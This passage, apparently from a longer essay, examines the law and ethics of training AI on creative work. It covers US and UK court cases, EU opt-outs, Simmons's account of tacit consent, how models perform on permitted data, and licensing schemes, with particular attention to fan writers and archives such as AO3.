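No exception in US copyright law depends on whether a maker has refused permission. Courts decide whether training is fair use by weighing its purpose, the kind of work, how much the developer copied and the effect on the work's market. A refusal matters little in this test. In a 1994 case over a rap parody of a Roy Orbison song, the Supreme Court noted that a use can be fair even after the owner has denied permission. Fan writers rely on the same principle when a novelist objects to their stories.

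Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had shown too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. Neither decision depended on whether the authors had opted out.

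Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) in The Rio Times. The settlement paid roughly $3,000 per book, but only for books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Hardly any fanwork meets these conditions.

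The same article reports that on September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of case summaries from the legal publisher Westlaw when it used them to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so its reasoning does not easily extend to chatbots, but the ruling confirms that training is not automatically fair use.

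Site owners have also tried to enforce their opt-outs through the federal ban on bypassing access controls. In December 2025 the judge handling the New York cases against OpenAI dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that ignoring robots.txt violates this ban. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, since it does not stop anyone from entering. A login or paywall is more likely to qualify as an access control.

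Websites' terms of use have a mixed record in court against scrapers. LinkedIn could not use a federal anti-hacking law to block the analytics firm hiQ from public profiles while their case was pending, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed X's contract claim against Bright Data, which scrapes and sells public data. X's users own their posts, and Alsup held that federal copyright law bars X from using its terms to create a private copyright system over them. A fan archive that sued a scraper for breaching its terms by copying its writers' stories would have to overcome the same objection.

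### The United Kingdom

British copyright law has an exception for non-commercial research but none for commercial AI training, so a company that trains on copyrighted work in the UK generally needs permission. The government had proposed an EU-style exception with an opt-out, which musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John opposed. On March 18, 2026, the government announced that this was no longer its preferred option. In a letter of October 13 (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary culture and media committee, complained that ministers had still not said what they would do instead. She also asked when they would publish a review of the ways creators can control their work online.

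Existing law protects less than it appears to. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim over training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. The High Court rejected most of its remaining claims in 2025, and Getty appealed. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reports that a leaked Australian plan would introduce an exemption with an opt-out.

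### What fan writers can gain

Suppose a university, a company and a hobbyist all train on the fan story from earlier, and the archive hosting it uses robots.txt to refuse AI training. In the EU, the university can ignore the refusal if it is doing scientific research. The company and the hobbyist must respect it if the courts accept the archive's refusal as the writer's own. But the AI Act's duties probably do not apply to the hobbyist, who adapts an existing model with a few hundred stories, so the writer would have to sue the hobbyist to enforce the refusal.

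EU law gives fan writers no right to credit from a model's developer and does not distinguish paid from free products. A reservation can indirectly support fan writers' norms on credit and commercial use. Once the exception no longer covers a story, a developer needs the writer's permission, and the writer can set conditions. A NonCommercial license, which has no effect where an exception applies, should then bind a company that trains in the EU.

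In the United States, fan writers would have to sue under ordinary copyright law, and their position is weak even before a court considers whether AI training is fair use. They must register a US story before suing over it, and the statute denies copyright to any part of a work that uses existing material unlawfully. A developer sued over a *Star Wars* story could therefore argue that the story itself infringes. The writer would then have to persuade the court that the story is fair use but that training AI on it is not.

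Restricting a story to logged-in readers helps its author in both the EU and the United States. The EU's mining exception covers only works that the developer can lawfully access, and in the United States a scraper that bypasses a login faces more legal risk than one that ignores robots.txt. Someone who scrapes through a free account does not bypass the login but does agree to the site's terms, which makes a contract claim easier.

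Writers who cannot afford a lawsuit can complain to the contact that each company signing the copyright chapter must name. Signatories promise to handle well-supported complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. They also accept complaints from authorized representatives, so an organization such as the one that runs AO3 could complain for many writers at once with their authorization. A complaint would need evidence that the company had copied the writers' stories. Archives have evidence of this kind that their writers lack, such as server logs showing that a named crawler visited a page it had been told not to crawl.

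## Can an opt-out count as consent?

EU law lets a company copy a drawing for training if the illustrator has not refused, but the illustrator may never have agreed to anything. Political philosophers have argued over a similar problem since the seventeenth century, when John Locke claimed that anyone who lives in a country, or merely travels on its highways, gives tacit consent to its government. *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons, 1979) rejects Locke's claim and sets out when silence does amount to consent.

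### When silence is an answer

In his example, a company chairman closes a board meeting by moving the next one from Thursday to Tuesday at eight, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have agreed to the change and must now attend. Simmons calls their consent tacit because of how they gave it, and thinks that it binds them as firmly as a spoken yes. It depends on five conditions:

1. The situation makes it clear that consent is at issue, and the person knows this.
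2. The person has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. The person can tell when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

If the chairman accepted objections only from members who could do a perfect back handspring, the members' silence would not count as consent. But members who stay silent out of ordinary nervousness about contradicting him still consent.

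Most creators whose work is already in a training set did not know that anyone was treating their silence as consent. More than half of the artists in the survey described earlier had never heard of robots.txt. OpenAI did not tell site owners how to block GPTBot until three years after it described GPT-3, and nobody can consent by failing to use a tool that does not exist yet. More creators know about scraping today, so if someone posts a new picture without opting out, their silence is somewhat stronger evidence of consent.

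Even a modest standard of understanding is hard to meet when people are asked to consent to AI training. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, people need to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to accept. With AI training, what they are being asked to accept is very broad. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* describes the decision as a choice between accepting every future use of a model and staying out entirely. A developer can also train later models on text or pictures that the first model generated, and by then nobody can trace the original makers.

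Opt-outs usually lack a deadline for objecting. Stability AI's arrangement with Spawning did set one, giving artists from December 2022 until March 3, 2023 to list pictures they wanted excluded. With a robots.txt file, an artist can add a refusal at any time, but developers rarely announce when they will finalize a model's training data, so the artist cannot tell when it becomes too late to refuse.

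How easy it is to object depends on where the work is. Someone with a personal website can add two lines to its robots.txt file, but a fan writer cannot edit AO3's. OpenAI's opt-out form for images takes one image at a time. A photographer who licenses a picture to a magazine has to rely on the magazine to opt out properly, and has no control over a pirate site. *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), the transcript of a panel on opt-outs, reports that copyright owners made this complaint to the US Copyright Office.

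The condition about harm is the easiest for opt-outs to meet, because it excludes only extreme consequences. A fan writer who locks a story to logged-in users loses some readers, which is probably not severe enough to violate it. Disappearing from Google Search can be much worse for an illustrator who finds clients there. Until Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, publishers who wanted to keep their work out of its chatbot, Bard, had to leave Search as well. Open Future's *AI and Creative Labor* reports that the French competition authority pointed this out when it fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments to news publishers. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, adds that consent does not bind if someone extracts it through exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. By that standard, silence could be an unreliable sign of consent even when opting out would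 do much less harm than ending a career.

An illustrator who runs a website, understands the opt-outs and decides not to use them comes close to giving tacit consent, at least to future training by companies that honor refusals, but few creators are in that position.

### Posting as a sign of agreement

A developer might argue that creators who put their work where anyone could open it accepted whatever people do with open pages. Simmons thinks Locke made a similar mistake when he treated travelling on a highway as consent to government. Simmons separates acts that express consent from acts that only "imply" it. An act may imply consent because it shows that someone would have agreed if asked, because it would be pointless unless the person were ready to agree, or because it creates the same duty that consent would have created. For example, joining a baseball game may oblige a player to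 accept the umpire's decisions. Simmons traces duties of this last kind to fairness or gratitude. A developer who relied on them would have to explain what fan writers owe the company, and that obligation would not come from the writers' consent.

A writer who objects to training still has a reason to post a story, because they want readers. Posting therefore leaves open what writers and artists would have said if a developer had asked for their consent.

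Some philosophers think Simmons demands too much. In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward changes the boardroom example so that one member daydreams through the chairman's announcement. The chairman would not be obviously wrong to tell this member, "If you did not object, you consented." Edward suggests that people can consent without intending to if they are responsible for the sign they gave. Developers could compare artists who ignored years of news about scraping to the daydreamer. But the daydreamer had joined the board, was in the room and could easily have listened, while most artists never received an announcement.

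Edward also suggests that someone who joins a board may agree in advance that silence will count as consent. This could apply to an art platform whose terms clearly say so, but not to a blogger who has no dealings with the company that runs the crawler.

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by treating tacit consent as a lawyer might, as a reasonable presumption that evidence can overturn. This helps defenders of opt-outs, since a presumption can be reasonable without always being right. Whether it is reasonable to presume that silent artists agree depends partly on how many of them do.

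### What 83 silent artists would say

Suppose that 75 of 100 artists would refuse AI training and that 17 have a refusal in place, all of them among the 75. Then 83 artists are silent, and the share of silent artists who would refuse is:

(75 − 17) / (100 − 17) = 58 / 83 ≈ 70%

Both numbers come from the study of artists described earlier, but from different samples: the 75 is a survey result and the 17 is a count of Squarespace sites. The 75 is also probably too high, because people say they will do more than they actually do. If only 50 of the 100 would refuse, the share of silent artists who would refuse falls to 33 of 83, or about 40 percent. For that share to be a majority, at least 59 of the 100 would have to refuse.

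An opt-in rule also makes mistakes. If the 25 willing artists were as slow to act as the others, about 6 would sign up and 19 would be left out despite being willing. Opt-out would then record the wrong choice for 58 artists, and opt-in for 19. Opt-out would make fewer mistakes in a group where fewer than half would refuse, which may be true of startups that want chatbots to mention them.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily people can correct them. A willing artist whom an opt-in rule leaves out can join the next dataset, but an unwilling artist cannot remove their pictures from a model already trained on them.

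### The case for opt-out

Some defenses of opt-out rest on the difficulty of asking permission, not on guesses about what artists want. David Holz, Midjourney's founder, said the company had not sought permission because nobody can trace a hundred million images to their owners and no registry exists. Open Future, which wants creators to have better opt-outs, sees some merit in his argument. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) cites an estimate that paying the people who wrote the text in a large dataset, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. An opt-in rule would also exclude work by people who cannot be found, such as anonymous creators, the dead and people who have abandoned old accounts. Open Future counts the freedom to use works that nobody manages as one of the four balances in EU law.

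These are good reasons to act without consent sometimes, but they do not show that the missing authors consented. Developers also cause some of the difficulty, for instance by building image datasets without recording which page each picture came from. Volunteers who rescue closing fan archives also act without an answer from some authors, but they write to the authors first and remove stories on request, and developers who train on scraped work usually do neither.

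A strict rule would harm researchers and small languages. Longpre and colleagues, cited by Open Future, warn that restrictions hit small companies and research projects hardest because they cannot afford licenses. EU law shields much research from refusals, but blanket blocking also affects web archives and search. Openly licensed text is scarce outside English, and Kandpal and colleagues focused on English. *Apertus*, by contrast, describes a model trained on 1,811 languages by a team that applied opt-outs even to old crawls. This is strong evidence for a carefully honored opt-out, but it gives little support to the looser versions that most developers use.

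Defenders of opt-outs also argue that opt-in favors rich developers. A large company can buy access to a news archive or Stack Overflow that a university laboratory cannot afford. This would be a serious problem if developers had to pay for everything. However, opt-outs already give rich developers the same advantage, since OpenAI has signed deals with publishers that once refused its crawler. Most fan writers do not want money, so a small non-profit that asked politely might get permission that a large company could not buy.

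Search engines set the precedent for opt-outs, since they have long copied pages without asking unless a site refuses. YouTube does much the same with music and video, according to Rendle and colleagues, while Spotify asks first. But nearly every site owner wanted to appear in search results, so search engines were usually right to treat silence as consent. By the calculation above, a developer who treats artists' silence as consent is probably wrong more often than right.

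### Opt-out as a limit instead of consent

A defender of opt-out can also drop the claim that silent creators agree and instead treat opt-out as a limit on copyright, like the freedom to quote or parody a book. Under the EU exception, for example, the law gives the permission, so it does not matter whether a silent creator agrees. Adam Rendle, the lawyer who chaired the panel, described opt-out as "a sort of loss for both sides". Some developers want to mine everything without checking for refusals, and rights owners want control without having to do anything to get it.

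The US Copyright Office took the opposite view in a draft report of May 2025. It found opt-outs inconsistent with the principle that using someone's work requires consent, though it accepted that Congress could create an exception and that a right to refuse would preserve some of the owner's control. The draft appeared the day after the government fired the Librarian of Congress, who appoints the Office's director. Thomas Sullivan, a lawyer on the same panel, doubted that the draft still represented the Office's position.

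Treating opt-out as a limit is the better defense because it does not assume that people who have never heard of robots.txt have agreed to anything. Supporters of AO3 cannot easily dismiss this defense, since the archive offers novelists no opt-out. But it has two consequences that AI companies may not like. First, creators lose the right to be asked in exchange for the right to refuse, so the limit is fair only if refusing works. At present, refusing works tolerably well for site owners dealing with the large companies' training crawlers, but badly for illustrators whose pictures circulate on other people's sites. Second, companies would have to stop presenting an available opt-out as evidence that creators agree. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained predicted that OpenAI's Media Manager would be "used to defend the mass exploitation of creative work", PetaPixel reports.

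### What models achieve on permitted data

How much developers give up by respecting creators' wishes depends on how much worse their models become without the missing data. Kandpal and colleagues tested a strict approach, using only text in the public domain or under licenses that allow any use, which excludes NonCommercial and NoDerivatives works. They collected eight terabytes from 30 sources, leaving out collections whose license labels they did not trust. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter language models called Comma on this text, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

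The smaller run beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was strong on factual knowledge and code but weak on some tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues note that one of these tests favors models familiar with personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which their collection covers poorly. So the gap appears in the kind of writing individuals do for each other, which is also where developers would most need to ask permission. Qwen3 8B, a newer model, beat Comma on most tests, but it had a much larger training budget of 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of permission.

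Honoring opt-outs removes less training data than requiring permission, since it keeps the work of everyone who is silent. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* compares two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on all of FineWeb-Edu and the other on the filtered version mentioned earlier, which has 8 percent fewer tokens. The unfiltered model averaged 42.5 on ten general tests and the filtered one 42.8, so there was no measurable loss. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6. The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on claims written to mislead it. In a separate experiment, training on medical publishers' pages improved medical knowledge.

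Part of the explanation is that the filtered model still learned from some of the excluded newspapers' text, which the team found republished on other sites. This means that refusing may not keep a work out of training. The test models were also very small, and a larger model might make better use of the missing pages.

The most recent evidence comes from *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026), which describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that can now interpret images and sound. As with the first version, the team treated opt-outs strictly and trained only on openly available data. The smaller model followed instructions better than every model the team compared it with, including models released without their training data. It also scored highest among fully open models of its size on tests of knowledge. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models in general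 still trail those whose training data is private.

The same project shows how much depends on whether developers keep or drop sites whose preferences they don't know. For MINT-1T, a collection of pages with pictures, the team had a database of robots.txt files that covered only some of the sites. Dropping every site missing from the database would have discarded about 96 percent of the collection, while dropping only the sites with a known refusal removed about 2 percent. Xu and colleagues report that they could not apply site-level refusals at all to datasets that list only the address where an image file is stored. So even developers who try hard to respect opt-outs can miss an illustrator's.

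### Ways of asking

Other arrangements involve seeking someone's consent before training starts. They differ in whose consent is sought and in how far they support the norms of credit, payment and permission.

| Arrangement | Credit | Money | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | None | None, unless a refusal leads to a deal | Not sought; the maker can refuse |
| Openly licensed datasets | In the dataset's records, rarely in the output | None | Given in advance to everyone, often before generative AI existed |
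| Fairly Trained certification | Left to the contract | Left to the contract | Required, but a label or agency can give it |
| Collective licensing | Left to the license | Shared among rights holders | Given by those who join |
| Paid crawling | None required | Paid to the site's owner | Given by the site's owner |
| Opt-in when someone uses the model | Can be a condition | Can be a condition | Given by the rights holder for particular uses |

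Openly licensed collections exist for pictures too. Spawning's PD12M holds 12.4 million images in the public domain or released from copyright by their makers. They come from Wikimedia Commons, museums and similar institutions, and the nature site iNaturalist. The collection leaves out contemporary artists who keep their rights, which protects them but also means that nobody has asked them. Kandpal and colleagues concede that an open license does not prove that the work's author had AI training in mind, and they regard their own dataset as a first step.

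Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires a company seeking the non-profit's label to use only training data that it owns, that is in the public domain, or that is covered by a suitable open license or a contract made for that purpose. Models that generate synthetic training data must meet the same standard, so a company cannot train on the output of a model that was itself trained on scraped work.

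A developer who relies on fair use cannot get Fairly Trained's certificate. Fairly Trained's *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* explains that creators who have to be asked can negotiate for compensation and credit. A record label can do this more than a musician signed to it, because the label's license counts as consent. Fairly Trained leaves open whether each creator should decide personally. It launched with nine certified companies, and an undated list on its site has 13 entries, mostly music and audio tools, with one family of language models, KL3M. Rightsholders in music are few and organized, which may explain why licensing has gone further there than in illustration or fan fiction.

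Collective licensing spreads the cost of asking permission over many works. *Catalog*, a directory of 54 schemes for controlling AI's use of data, last updated in May 2026, lists a collective license for published text from the UK's Copyright Licensing Agency, whose first opt-in stage opened in March 2026. It also lists SourceAudio, which pays music rights holders who opt in. SourceAudio reports more than 14 million songs and nearly $10 million a year from eight contracts. Spread evenly, that is about 70 cents per song per year, before the company takes any share. At that rate, a catalog owner with 100,000 songs would receive about $70,000 a year, which might matter to them, but a songwriter with 40 songs would receive less than $30.

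Paid crawling moves the decision to the website's owner. Cloudflare lets owners charge crawlers for each page, and its servers send more than a billion "payment required" replies a day, according to *Catalog*, though that figure doesn't show how many crawlers paid. TollBit offers a similar service to more than 4,000 publishers, and over 1,500 organizations support RSL, a format for stating a site's terms and price. A recipe blogger who owns the site may gain from these tools. On a platform, the money goes to the company. A fan archive that charged for its stories would break the norm against selling them.

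*Yes, But Not Always* proposes seeking consent when someone uses a model. A rights holder would set conditions, for example that teachers may use a song's style but advertisers may not, and software would check each user's request against them before the model answered. Work would be excluded unless its owner had opted in. The paper, by researchers at Sony AI, includes a case study in music. The system would suit an illustrator who worries about imitation of a recognizable style. It would do less for a fan writer whose story is one of millions, since a user who asks for a romance names no writer. It would also still depend on the developer to run the software honestly.

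### Can a community refuse?

Most of these arrangements assume that each work has an owner who can say yes or no, but some works have no such owner. *Yes, But Not Always* gives the examples of folk songs and struggle songs, which often have no traceable author and which the communities that cherish them may not regard as anyone's property. Indigenous communities can already attach Traditional Knowledge Labels, designed by the organization Local Contexts, to state their cultural conditions for using knowledge and data. *Catalog* also lists a framework from the research group GovLab in which communities set conditions for reusing data, including for AI training. Outsiders still have to decide to respect the conditions that communities set in these ways.

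Fandom resembles these cases in that thousands of fans built the Omegaverse together, so one writer who agrees to training hands over conventions that others made. But fans also let each other use those conventions freely, and a communal right to forbid their use would restrict fan writers long before it restricted an AI company. Fandom also has no body that can speak for all its members, and a minority of writers welcome AI training.

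A community can more plausibly refuse access to a collection that it runs. AO3's operators can ask crawlers to stay away from the whole archive without claiming to own any story in it. A writer who wants to be included loses little, because they keep the copyright and can post the story elsewhere or give it to a dataset. If the operators instead agreed to training, a writer who objected could not remove their story from the resulting model. An archive therefore needs much less authority from its members to refuse for them than to consent for them. If it tells them that it has refused and how to choose differently, each writer also keeps the final decision about their own stories.
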